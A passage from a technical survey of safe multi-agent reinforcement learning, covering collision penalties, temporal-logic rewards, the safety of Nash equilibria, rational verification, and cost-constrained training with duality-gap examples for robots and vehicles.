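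This removes the need for an enormous accident penalty, but safety now depends on the planner, which needs correct predictions of the other vehicles and at least one allowed path. In the experiments, it planned one second ahead, using ten points 0.1 seconds apart. A car at 60 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about two seconds to stop, so a path could satisfy every constraint and still end where a crash is unavoidable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not prove that this never happens. They tried the system on a simulated double merge, where cars from two roads cross into each other's lanes, but they used proprietary software and did not compare the system with any other. They call the result a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment.

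### More robots, different weights

A penalty weight that works on one warehouse floor may fail on a busier one. In the example with 100 and 102 parcels, the penalty had to exceed 20. Suppose crowding makes the careful robots wait longer, and the reckless policy now delivers ten more parcels than the safe one. Even if each policy's collision risk stays the same, the penalty then has to exceed 100. Crowding also creates more chances to collide, because three robots form 3 pairs and nine form 36.

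Du and colleagues tested simulated robots that each have to reach a goal without hitting anything. They trained two methods, InforMARL and RMAPPO, with a collision penalty half as large as the reward for reaching the goal. They trained two others, RMACPO and their own SS-MARL, with a limit on expected collisions instead. There were as many obstacles as robots, and the space grew in proportion. The table shows the average collision cost over 100 test runs. In the two methods that use a limit, all robots shared one policy network.

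| Robots | InforMARL (penalty) | RMAPPO (penalty) | SS-MARL (limit) | RMACPO (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9 | 10.4 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 13.9 | 4.1 | 23.5 |
| 9 | 14.0 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 38.2 |

InforMARL's collision cost tripled when the team grew from three robots to six, even though Du and colleagues trained it afresh for each team size. Larger penalties did not make the robots safer and kept the rewards from converging, so raising $\beta$ until the collisions stop may not work.

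RMACPO used a limit and had access to global information, yet it did worse than InforMARL at every team size, so the table does not show that a limit is always better than a penalty. SS-MARL and InforMARL both use graph networks, which let each robot combine information from its neighbours. This probably explains much of their lead over the other two methods. With teams of nine, all the robots reached their goals in only 3% of SS-MARL's test runs and in none of the other methods' runs.

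Du and colleagues also trained SS-MARL robots in a team of three and tested them in teams of up to 96. They report fewer than five collisions per robot in runs of 200 steps. That is impressive for such a large team, but it does not show that the robots kept to the limit used in the main comparison, which was one collision per robot per run.

A tuned penalty can carry over to larger teams, however. In *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, So and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drones in teams of three to five to carry a load on cables, and tested them in teams of up to eight. They compared several penalty weights, including one that was raised twice during training, with a method based on barrier functions, which a later section explains. The penalty with weight 0.5 did about as well overall as the barrier method on reward and safety,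 but it was less precise. Under a stricter goal of bringing the load within 10 cm of its target, the penalty-trained drones succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 84% for drones trained with the barrier method.

Neither method was safe enough for a warehouse operator. In a separate test with five drones, Choi and colleagues report a safety rate of 76.2% for the barrier method, meaning the share of drones that met every constraint throughout a run. The share of runs in which all five did so can't be higher and may be much lower. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) compares nine ways of training, with different penalties and with or without a filter that corrects unsafe actions. Its own method, which combines the filter, gradual training and a penalty, had the clearest advantage in the scenario with more agents.

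These results are hard to compare because they are based on different measures of safety. The training score is not a reliable measure because it combines task reward and penalty, so it can rise while collisions increase. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* therefore also reports a violation rate, which counts an episode as a failure if it contains any violation. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) adds a "safe success rate", the share of episodes in which the agents reach the goal without any violations. This share can't be calculated from the separate success and violation rates alone. If 90% of episodes reach the goal and 90% are free of violations, between 80% and 90% do both.

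### Rewards derived from temporal logic

With hand-made penalties, somebody has to translate each requirement into numbers. Hammond, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, automate this step for requirements in LTL. Their algorithm, Almanac, takes a set of formulas $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_m$ with weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$ and looks for the joint policy that solves

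$$\max_\pi \; \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\varphi_j),$$

where $\Pr_\pi(\varphi_j)$ is the probability that a run satisfies formula $\varphi_j$.

Almanac converts each formula into an automaton, a state machine that tracks what matters for the formula during a run. For "never enter an unsafe state", the automaton needs only two states, "safe so far" and "failed", and it never leaves "failed". The agents learn from the states of both the environment and the automata. They receive a reward of 1 whenever an automaton is in an accepting state, which here means "safe so far". Almanac applies its discount factor $\gamma$ only at rewarded steps, so a long route does not reduce the value of a formula about reaching a place. A run with infinitely many rewards has a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and a run with only $k$ rewards has a total of $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$.

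The discount factor has to be close to 1 for this to work. At $\gamma = 0.99$, robots that collide after 500 steps still earn 99.3% of the total for a run without collisions. Hammond and colleagues show that for some $\gamma$ below 1, the best policy under these rewards also maximises the weighted sum of probabilities. How close $\gamma$ must be to 1 depends on those probabilities and on how many rewards a failing run can collect, and the designer generally knows neither in advance.

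According to its convergence theorem, Almanac comes within a certain margin of an optimum as training continues indefinitely. If each agent keeps its own policy, this may be only a local optimum, like the one in which both commuters take the train. To reach the global optimum, every agent has to store the whole joint policy and use the same random numbers, so that they all compute the same joint action and each carries out its own part.

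The theorem assumes finite sets of states and actions, and that every state can be reached from every other under any policy. Once a robot team has violated a safety formula, it can never return to "safe so far", so the second assumption can hold for such a formula only if restarting the episode counts as a transition. The margin is zero if the policy class is rich enough, for instance with a very large neural network. Otherwise it contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it grows as $\gamma$ approaches 1, where the rewards match the formulas best. The theorem gives no bound for a finite amount of training.

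Hammond and colleagues tested Almanac on small random games with one to five agents, and used PRISM to calculate the best possible result. After 5,000 episodes, the average gap in the weighted probability ranged from 0.01 to 0.54, with most between 0.1 and 0.3. They call these results preliminary. A gap of 0.1 would be far too large for a system that has to be safe with probability 0.99.

Closing the gap would still not guarantee a required level of safety, because the objective doesn't include one. Suppose one joint policy completes the deliveries with probability 1 and stays safe with probability 0.90, while another has probabilities of 0.85 and 0.99. With equal weights, the first scores 0.95 and the second 0.92, so Almanac should choose the first even if the operator requires 0.99. The second scores higher only if safety has more than 62.5% of the weight. The engineer therefore still has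 to tune weights, and with more policies to choose from, the right one may again score below some other policy at every weight. Giving safety all the weight does produce the safest possible policy, but that policy may leave the robots parked. If even the safest policy reaches only 0.95, Almanac returns it without indicating that the requirement can't be met.

Test runs can't show whether learned policies satisfy formulas about unlimited time. Hammond and colleagues note that a condition may hold in every state of a sample even though the probability that it holds forever is zero. They therefore needed a model checker, PRISM, to evaluate the policies, and for some of the larger games it could not finish within twelve hours and 16 GB of memory.

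## Agents with separate goals and the safety of their equilibria

Almanac maximises one weighted objective on behalf of every agent. When two firms run robots in the same warehouse, each firm trains for its own return, so there is no common objective to weight. At best, training then usually reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no robot can increase its own return by changing only its own policy. This condition concerns only incentives, so a joint policy can satisfy it and still cause crashes.

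### A junction with three equilibria

Suppose two robots from different firms meet at the warehouse crossing, and each either goes or yields. A robot receives a reward of 1 if it goes while the other yields, 0 if it yields, and $-c$ if both go and crash.

| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes | $-c,\ -c$ | $1,\ 0$ |
| Robot 1 yields | $0,\ 1$ | $0,\ 0$ |

In two of the equilibria, both of them safe, one robot always goes and the other always yields. The robot that yields would crash if it went, and the robot that goes would lose its payoff of 1 if it yielded.

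In the third equilibrium, both robots randomise. If robot 2 goes with probability $p$, going earns robot 1 an average of $(1-p) - pc$, while yielding earns 0. The two are equal when

$$p = \frac{1}{1+c},$$

and robot 1 then has nothing to gain from any change. If both robots go with this probability, neither can improve, and they crash with probability $1/(1+c)^2$.

| Crash cost $c$ | Both go (crash) | Exactly one goes | Both wait |
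|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 99 | 0.01% | 1.98% | 98.01% |
| 999 | 0.0001% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

At $c = 999$ the crash probability is one in a million, mainly because the robots hardly use the crossing. There are $2c$ successful crossings for each crash, so the robots crash about once per 2,000 successful crossings. No finite penalty $c$ brings the crash probability to zero, so this equilibrium always violates the LTL formula "never crash". It is also bad for the firms, since each robot earns 0 on average, the same as if it always yielded.

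All three joint policies are Nash equilibria, so a joint policy can meet the definition without being safe. Choosing the highest total return rules out the random equilibrium, because the safe ones have a total of 1, but the two firms still disagree about whose robot should go first. If both robots run the same policy network and see the crossing in the same way, they go with the same probability and can reach only the random equilibrium. A traffic light that both can see removes the problem. If it gives each robot priority half the time, neither gains by disobeying, and each earns 0.5 on average without any crashes.

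Agents trained in separate runs can be unsafe together even if every run ended in a safe equilibrium. Suppose firm A trains its robot to use a crossing with a simulated partner, and the partner learns to yield. Firm B trains its robot the same way, with the same result. Neither robot crashes in its final tests, but when the two meet at a real crossing, both go, and they crash every time. If each run is equally likely to end with the robot going or yielding, a pair from separate runs has a 1/4 chance of always crashing, a 1/4 chance of blocking the crossing because both yield, and a 1/2 chance of working. A clean record with a training partner is no evidence of safety with a different partner.

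Learning may not reach an equilibrium. If one robot wants to be in the same aisle as another, and the other wants to avoid it, each robot's best reply makes the other move, and they can keep switching aisles indefinitely. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, measured how far learned policies were from an equilibrium in simulated road junctions. They ran a Q-learning method for all cars in parallel, ten times in each of five settings. In four settings, at least one car could have raised its chance of success by an average of 20 to 51 percentage points by changing only its own policy. In the fifth, with five cars, no run finished within 24 hours. The method came from research on cooperative teams, so other algorithms might do better, but a designer can't assume that trained agents are in equilibrium.

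### Checking whether the equilibria are safe

Rational verification is a form of model checking that considers only the runs that agents would produce in equilibrium. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, give each agent a goal in LTL. An agent prefers runs that satisfy its goal to runs that don't, and cares about nothing else. For a game $G$ and a formula $\varphi$, they define two problems:

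$$\text{E-Nash: } \rho(\pi) \models \varphi \text{ for some } \pi \in \mathrm{NE}(G), \qquad \text{A-Nash: } \rho(\pi) \models \varphi \text{ for all } \pi \in \mathrm{NE}(G).$$

Here $\mathrm{NE}(G)$ is the set of Nash equilibria, $\rho(\pi)$ is the run that joint policy $\pi$ produces, and $\models$ means "satisfies". If $\varphi$ is "never crash", a yes to E-Nash means that a safe equilibrium exists, but someone still has to get the agents to play it. A yes to A-Nash means that the agents are safe in whichever equilibrium they reach. The answer to A-Nash is also yes when the game has no equilibrium, so the designer should check that one exists before relying on it.

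In an example from Gutierrez and colleagues, two robots start in opposite corners of a 4 × 4 grid with obstacles. Each robot's goal is to reach the other's starting corner, and both must move at every step. In one layout, only one robot has a pair of free cells where it can step back and forth while the other passes. This layout has no safe equilibrium. A second layout, with room for both robots to wait, has a safe equilibrium.

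In this example, the robots' goals do not include avoiding collisions, and the movement rules keep robots off obstacles but not out of each other's cells. Each robot can therefore always reach its corner, and it does so in every equilibrium. In the first layout, every equilibrium contains a collision, because a safe joint policy would leave one robot short of its corner, and that robot would do better by driving through the other. In the second layout, some equilibria are safe, but the robots can also collide and then continue to their corners, which is an equilibrium because both reach their goals. The answer for the second layout is therefore yes to E-Nash and no to A-Nash. To get a yes to both, a designer has to add collision avoidance to the robots' goals or change the moves available to them.

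The algorithm tries every possible set of winners, the agents that reach their goals. For each losing agent, it finds the states from which the others can jointly keep that agent from its goal. It then discards every move that would let a losing agent reach a state where the others can no longer stop it. If the rest of the game contains a run that satisfies $\varphi$ and all the winners' goals, that run belongs to an equilibrium. The agents follow the run until one of them deviates, and the others then punish the deviator by blocking it.

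Punishment can also sustain unsafe equilibria. Suppose the junction robots meet forever, care only about their long-run average payoff, and have $c = 9$. In every 40 meetings, each goes first 19 times and they crash twice, on a fixed schedule. Each robot earns $19 - 18 = 1$ per cycle. If either refuses to crash, the other goes at every later meeting, and the refuser can then average at most 0. Neither gains by refusing, so the schedule is an equilibrium, even though the robots crash in one meeting out of 20. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter concept, also requires agents to act in their own interest after a deviation. The schedule meets this requirement too, because always going is in the punisher's interest once the other robot yields.

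These checks take a lot of computation. With LTL goals, E-Nash and A-Nash are 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time grows like $2^{2^n}$ for problems of size $n$. This growth comes mainly from the length of the goals. In the bound that Gutierrez and colleagues use, a goal of length 4 can need an automaton with 65,536 states, and a goal of length 5 can need one with over four billion. The time grows only polynomially with the number of states in the game, but exponentially with the number of agents. If there are more than two agents and they can't observe everything, no algorithm can decide in general whether an equilibrium exists.

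Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, show that simpler goals reduce the cost. One option is GR(1), a fragment of LTL for requirements such as "if requests keep coming, deliveries keep happening". Another is mean payoff, where each agent wants a high long-run average. Their results for E-Nash are:

| Agents' goals | Formula to check | Complexity |
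|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | Polynomial for a fixed number of agents |
| Mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

A PSPACE-complete problem needs only a polynomial amount of memory, though the known algorithms may take exponential time. Ordinary model checking of LTL formulas is also PSPACE-complete, so the equilibrium analysis in those two rows stays in the same complexity class. The rows with a GR(1) formula do not directly cover "never crash", because a GR(1) formula depends only on what happens infinitely often, and a single crash would not affect it. A designer can get around this by recording any crash permanently in the state, so that "the record is clean infinitely often" means the same as "never crash".

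The 2020 paper introduces a tool, EVE, that runs these checks. On a communication protocol with six agents and 64 states, EVE took about eleven minutes for E-Nash and six for A-Nash. With seven agents and 128 states, it exceeded the two-hour limit on both. Two competing tools failed at five agents. On a voting protocol whose model has only nine states, EVE handled eight agents in about eight minutes for E-Nash and twelve for A-Nash. These models are far smaller than a model of a warehouse would be, since just two robots on a 10 × 10 grid have 10,000 combinations of positions.

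A positive answer to A-Nash guarantees safety only if the agents have the goals in the model and play an equilibrium. The parallel Q-learners at the road junction would have violated the second assumption. EVE also considers only deterministic policies. For a single meeting at the warehouse crossing, such a check would find the two safe equilibria but miss the randomised one, which has crashes.

A firm usually controls only its own robots. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) therefore studies a variant in which one agent, the leader, follows a given controller, and the check covers every rational response by the other agents. This suits a firm that can describe its own robots exactly but knows only the goals of the other firm's robots. The check gives no assurance if those robots respond irrationally, for instance because they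 are still learning.

### Searching for an equilibrium that serves the agents well

Jothimurugan and colleagues search for a good equilibrium instead of relying on learning to converge to one. Their method needs a simulator but no known model. A user writes a specification for each agent from four building blocks: reach a certain kind of state, do so while always staying within a safe set, do one thing after another, or do one of two things. An agent's score $J_i(\pi)$ is the probability that a run satisfies its specification. The method looks for an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium with a high average score across agents, known as social welfare. In an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its score by more than $\epsilon$ by changing only its own policy. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, an agent could gain at most five percentage points in its chance of success.

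The search first collects candidates. For every subset of agents, it combines their specifications into a graph of subgoals, in which each path leads to success for the whole subset. It treats all the agents as a single learner and trains a policy for each step in the graph. It then combines the policies along each path into a joint policy and ranks the joint policies by estimated welfare. This keeps the number of candidates independent of the number of states, though it grows quickly with the number of agents and the length of their specifications.

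The cooperatively trained candidates are usually not equilibria, so the search tries to turn each one into an equilibrium by adding punishments, starting with the highest welfare. For each agent $j$, it solves a game in which $j$ tries to raise its score after deviating and all the others work together to lower it. The value of this game, $\mathrm{dev}_j$, is the best score that $j$ can get by deviating. The search accepts the candidate if, for every agent,

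$$\widetilde{\mathrm{dev}}_j \le J_j(\pi) + \epsilon - \delta,$$

where the tilde marks an estimate from simulation and $\delta$ is a margin for its error. With probability at least $1-p$, any joint policy that the search returns is an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium. The user chooses $p$, and smaller values of $p$ and $\delta$ require more simulation. The proof also assumes that the simulator can try any action from any state it has already visited, which rules out running the procedure on a warehouse floor.

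Their main example has four cars at a junction. The black car wants to cross before the green and orange ones, while the blue, green and orange cars all want to cross before the black one. The blue car must also stay a car length ahead of the green and orange ones. At most three cars can succeed, and the blue, green and orange cars do if the black car waits. But the black car can slip into the gap behind the blue car, and the others can't prevent it. The search therefore rejects this plan and ends with an equilibrium in which the black and blue cars succeed.

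The experiments compared the search with parallel Q-learning and with a method that estimates the game and then computes an equilibrium step by step ("value iteration" in the table). All three used a similar number of simulation steps. The table shows average welfare, where 1 would mean every car always succeeds. The four-car example is setting 3.

| Setting | Cars | Search | Value iteration | Parallel Q-learning |
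|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.58 | 0.05 | None finished |

In setting 2, value iteration found joint policies that were almost perfectly stable but nearly useless, with a welfare of 0.04. In setting 4, where all the cars can succeed, value iteration did better than the search, but only four of its ten runs finished in time. The search finished every run, and the cars could gain almost nothing by deviating from the policies it found. The search needed about 2 million simulation steps for three cars, 13 million for four and 62 million for five, even though each car has only two actions, move and stay.

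The search can also miss good equilibria. In setting 2, the blue car no longer has to keep its distance, and three cars could succeed if the blue car waited in the middle of the junction until the two behind it caught up. No such policy was among the candidates, so the search returned an equilibrium in which two cars succeed.

The guarantee limits what an agent can gain by deviating, not crashes. Avoiding collisions is part of each car's own specification, so a crash lowers the scores of the cars involved, but an equilibrium with low scores still satisfies the guarantee. A car that can't succeed scores zero whether it crashes or not. Someone who needs a bound on collisions has to check the returned joint policy separately.

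The punishments may be dangerous too. The other agents choose whatever lowers the deviator's score most, which could mean ramming it if its specification forbids collisions. No agent is punished while everyone follows the plan. But the policies react to the actions that other agents have chosen, and a real robot usually sees only where the others have moved. A robot that stops because its wheels slip could therefore look like a deviator and trigger the punishment. Engineers could allow only harmless punishments, such as refusing to give way, but weaker punishments would sustain fewer equilibria. A later section covers deliberate breaches after deployment.

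### Changing the rewards so that safe behaviour is stable

A designer who controls the rewards can try to remove the unsafe equilibria. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues developed a method of this kind, which *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes for a single agent. The agent has an individual reward $R_0$ and an ethical reward made up of a normative part $R_N$ and an evaluative part $R_E$. A policy is "ethical optimal" if it has the highest possible ethical value. The designer combines the rewards into one,

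$$R_0 + w\,(R_N + R_E),$$

and chooses the smallest weight $w$ for which every optimal policy is ethical optimal. A smaller weight interferes less with what the agent is learning to do.

Such a weight exists in a finite problem because there are finitely many policies that don't randomise, so there is a positive gap $g$ between the best ethical value and the next best. If individual returns never differ by more than $D$, then with any $w$ above $D/g$ an agent loses more than it gains by behaving unethically. This guarantee is stronger than the previous section's bound for penalties, which only brought the expected cost close to zero. When violations are rare, however, $g$ can be tiny, so $w$ may have to be enormous, which brings back the difficulties of learning with very large penalties.

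As with penalties, the guarantee covers only an optimal policy, which training may not find. The designer also has to know the values well enough to calculate $w$, and the ethical reward has to match the safety specification. An ethical optimal policy is the best available by that reward, so if even the best policy causes some accidents, the guarantee does not rule them out.

With several agents, the corresponding aim is a reward that makes safe joint behaviour an equilibrium and allows no unsafe equilibrium. A large weight isn't enough for that. At the warehouse crossing, the weight is the crash penalty $c$, and the equilibrium with crashes remains at every finite value of $c$. Each robot's best choice depends on the other's, so when the penalty rises, both robots go less often, which makes going less risky again.

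A small penalty for breaking a priority rule works better than a large penalty for crashing, because it makes the two robots' situations different. Suppose robot 1 has priority, and robot 2 receives a penalty $f$ whenever it goes while robot 1 is at the crossing. Going then gives robot 2 a reward of at most $1 - f$. If $f$ is greater than 1, robot 2 does best to yield whatever robot 1 does, and robot 1 does best to go. This is the only equilibrium, and it is safe. A penalty of 1.01 is therefore enough to rule out unsafe equilibria, which a crash penalty of 999 could not do.

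This works only if somebody can impose the fine on robot 2, so its owner has to accept it or a regulator has to require it. The fine must also exceed the most that robot 2 could gain by going first. If an urgent order makes going first worth 5, a fine of 1.01 no longer keeps robot 2 back, and the original problem returns. A strict priority rule can also leave robot 2 waiting a long time, which its owner may find harder to accept than the fine. Limits on total cost that several agents share change the set of equilibria in a different way, which the next section explains.

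### Agents with several objectives each

So far, each agent has had a single score. In practice, each firm may care about speed, energy use and risk, and may combine them into a non-linear score rather than a weighted sum. For example, a firm may count a robot as acceptable only if its average accident rate stays below a threshold. Nash proved that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium, possibly with randomisation, when each agent maximises the average of a single payoff. When agents maximise non-linear scores of averages instead, an equilibrium may not exist.

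Suppose robot 1 has parcels for robot 2 and earns 1 if both choose the same aisle. Robot 2's owner wants to avoid queues, so robot 2 earns 1 if they choose different aisles. Both owners also like a robot to keep to one aisle in the long run, because it then needs less recalibration. If robot 1 goes left with probability $x$ and robot 2 with probability $y$, robot 1's score is

$$u_1 = xy + (1-x)(1-y) + k\left(x^2 + (1-x)^2\right), \qquad k > 0.$$

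The last term is $k$ for a robot that always uses the same aisle and $k/2$ for one that divides its time equally. For any fixed $y$, the score curves upwards as $x$ changes, so its maximum occurs only at $x = 0$ or $x = 1$. The same holds for robot 2, so in a Nash equilibrium each robot would always use one aisle. But if they use the same aisle, robot 2 gains by switching, and if they use different ones, robot 1 does, so no Nash equilibrium exists.

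The result depends on judging averages rather than each run, a distinction that Rădulescu and colleagues stress. If the owners applied the same formula to each run separately, the last term would always be $k$, since a robot uses only one aisle per run. The game would then have an equilibrium in which both robots choose an aisle at random. The choice between the two readings therefore determines whether a stable outcome exists here, though whoever specifies the system may see it as an accounting detail.

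Röpke's doctoral dissertation, *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (2026), reduces games with several objectives to games with one payoff per agent and a continuous range of actions, and shows how their equilibria correspond. In the aisle example, "go left 30% of the time" becomes a single action with a single score. Researchers can then apply existing results on continuous games, including the conditions under which an equilibrium exists and the algorithms for finding one. Röpke tests a version of fictitious play, in which each agent responds to the others' average behavior so far, on games that include a price competition between sellers.

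The reduction can't create an equilibrium in a game that has none. In a game like the aisle example, "every equilibrium is safe" is vacuously true and tells us nothing about whether the robots will behave safely. They will keep adapting to each other for as long as they learn, so a safety argument has to cover every joint policy they pass through.

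## Training under explicit cost limits

Under an explicit cost limit, the engineer states how many collisions are acceptable on average, and the training algorithm searches for a penalty per collision that keeps the robots within that limit. This replaces tuning by hand, in which the engineer sets the penalty and finds out afterwards how many collisions the robots cause. For a single agent, there is a proof that replacing the limit with a suitable penalty does not worsen the best achievable result. The proof does not extend to several agents that randomise independently, and the usual algorithms can then return policies that break the limit.

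### The constrained Markov game

A constrained Markov game is a Markov game with one or more cost functions $c_k(s,a)$, each with a limit $d_k$. A joint policy $\pi$ is feasible if its expected total cost $C_k(\pi)$ is at most $d_k$ for every $k$.

Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, call cost limits coupled when the cost depends on the agents' joint action. For example, a robot that crosses the others' path at full speed stays within a collision limit if they wait but exceeds it if they don't.

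A team with a shared reward looks for the joint policy with the highest return within the cost limits. For agents with separate rewards, Alatur and colleagues adapt the Nash equilibrium so that no agent can gain by switching to another policy that keeps the joint policy within the limits. Switches that would break a limit don't count, so a joint policy can be an equilibrium simply because the limits rule out every switch that would benefit an agent.

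An explicit cost limit can produce infinitely many equilibria, as the warehouse crossing shows. Suppose the two firms drop the crash penalty and agree that the robots may crash in at most 1% of meetings. If the robots go with probabilities $x$ and $y$, they crash with probability $xy$. Without a penalty, a robot never loses by going more often, so each raises its probability until they crash as often as the limit allows. Every pair with $xy = 0.01$ is an equilibrium. In one of these, each robot goes 10% of the time and earns only 0.09.

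A limit of exactly zero works better because it leaves only the two equilibria in which one robot always goes and the other always yields. No finite crash penalty could achieve this. But the definition assumes that each firm respects the shared limit even when breaking it would benefit that firm. A zero limit also leaves no slack, and most of the theory below requires some slack.

Alatur and colleagues study potential games, in which a single function $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as an agent's return whenever that agent alone changes its policy. The simplest case is a team with a shared reward, where $\Phi$ is the team's return. Some models of traffic congestion are also potential games. Alatur and colleagues prove that the feasible joint policy with the highest $\Phi$ is an equilibrium under the cost limits. Finding this policy directly is impractical because the agents usually don't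 know $\Phi$, and the limits make each agent's allowed policies depend on the other agents' policies.

### How a multiplier method works

The standard approach moves the limits into the objective. Each limit gets a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$, and the team's objective becomes the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) + \sum_k \lambda_k \left(d_k - C_k(\pi)\right).$$

For fixed multipliers, this is a penalised return plus a constant. The algorithm then repeats a short cycle:

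1. Train the agents on the reward $R - \sum_k \lambda_k c_k$ with any ordinary method.
2. Run the resulting joint policy and estimate each cost $C_k(\pi)$.
3. Raise $\lambda_k$ if the cost is over its limit and lower it if the cost is under, but never below zero:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\left\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\left(C_k(\pi) - d_k\right)\right\}.$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the multipliers change. Researchers call this a primal-dual method because it alternates between updating the policy (the primal variable) and the multipliers (the dual variables). Agents with separate rewards can use the same cycle if each agent subtracts the weighted costs from its own reward.

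The earlier choice between rushing, taking turns and parking shows how adjusting the multiplier improves on a fixed weight. The three options scored (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on task and safety, and the operator needed an average safety score of at least 4. With a multiplier $\lambda$, rushing is worth $10 - 4\lambda$, taking turns 4 and parking $6\lambda$. The robots therefore rush while $\lambda$ is below 1 and park while it is above 1. Each round of rushing raises $\lambda$ by $4\eta$ and each round of parking lowers it by $6\eta$, so the robots end up rushing in 60% of rounds and parking in the rest. This is the best mix that meets the requirement, and the engineer didn't have to find a weight.

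However, the robots mix rushing and parking only across rounds. In any single round, they either always rush or always park. If training stops in a rushing round and the engineer deploys that round's policy, its safety score is 0.

### Why a single agent loses nothing

The best feasible return is the primal value $P^*$. The multiplier method works towards the dual value

$$D^* = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_\pi\; L(\pi, \lambda),$$

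which is never smaller than $P^*$. The difference $D^* - P^*$ is the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that for a single agent the gap is zero if rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare. The second condition is known as Slater's condition.

Their proof describes each policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time the agent spends in each state-action pair. Returns and costs are weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are the average of theirs, so the occupation measures form a convex set. This means that at a limit halfway between two others, the agent can earn at least the average of the best returns at those two. The curve of best return against limit is therefore concave, and for every limit there is a penalty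 weight at which the penalised problem has the same value as the constrained one.

The result holds approximately for neural networks. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within $\epsilon$, its occupation measure differs from that policy's by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the error in the occupation measure can therefore be up to 100 times the error in the policy.

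### Why several agents can lose

This argument fails for two robots that share a crossing. "Robot 1 goes and robot 2 yields" is a product policy, and so is the reverse. Their average is the traffic light described earlier, which robots that act independently can't reproduce.

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, express independence as quadratic equations on the occupation measure. These equations make the set of allowed measures non-convex, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for problems of this form. Neither cost limits nor independence makes the problem hard alone. A single agent with cost limits faces a linear program, and a team without limits always has an optimal deterministic joint policy, which is automatically a product policy. The combination is hard because a limit can make randomising worthwhile,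 and independent agents can't coordinate their random choices.

Alatur and colleagues use a game small enough to solve by hand to prove that the gap can be positive. Two agents share a reward and play once, each choosing action 1 or 2. Each cell of the table gives the reward, then the cost.

| | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 3, cost 0 | 2, cost 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses 2 | 2, cost 0 | 4, cost 1 |

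The expected cost may be at most 1/2. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the two agents choose action 2. The expected reward is

$$3(1-p)(1-q) + 2p(1-q) + 2(1-p)q + 4pq = 3 - p - q + 3pq,$$

and the expected cost is $pq$. For any given cost $pq = k$, the reward is highest when $p + q$ is smallest, which means $p = q = \sqrt{k}$. The reward is then $3 - 2\sqrt{k} + 3k$. This expression first falls and then rises as $k$ grows, so its maximum is at one end of the allowed range. At $k = 0$ it is 3, and at $k = 1/2$ it is $4.5 - \sqrt{2} \approx 3.09$. The true optimum is therefore about 3.09, with each agent choosing action 2 about 71% of the time.

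The dual value comes from maximising the Lagrangian $3 - p - q + 3pq + \lambda(1/2 - pq)$ for each $\lambda$. If one agent's probability is fixed, this expression is a straight line in the other's, so its maximum is always at a pair of definite actions:

$$\max_{p,q} L = \max\left\{3 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 4 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right\}.$$

The first term corresponds to both agents choosing 1, and the second to both choosing 2. Their maximum is smallest at $\lambda = 1$, where both terms equal 3.5. The duality gap is $3.5 - 3.09 \approx 0.41$.

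At $\lambda = 1$, both maximisers have the same penalised reward. In one, both agents choose 1, incur no cost and earn 3. In the other, both choose 2 and incur a cost of 1, twice the limit. The true optimum does not maximise the penalised reward at any multiplier, so training on that reward will not find it.

The agents can reach the optimum if they share a coin. If both see the same fair coin and choose 1 on heads and 2 on tails, they earn $(3+4)/2 = 3.5$ at an expected cost of exactly 1/2. But this optimum isn't safe in any everyday sense, because the costly joint action occurs half the time, as it does under the best independent policy. If that action were a collision, the agents would satisfy the specification under either policy and still collide in half of their games on average.

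Stricter limits narrow the gap but don't make the method safer. If the limit is $d$ instead of 1/2, the shared coin earns $3 + d$, and so does the multiplier method in theory. Independent agents can't earn more than 3 unless $d$ exceeds 4/9.

| Limit | Best independent reward | Reward with a shared coin | Gap | Cost if both choose 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 0.41 | 2 times the limit |
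| 0.1 | 3 | 3.10 | 0.10 | 10 times the limit |
| 0.01 | 3 | 3.01 | 0.01 | 100 times the limit |

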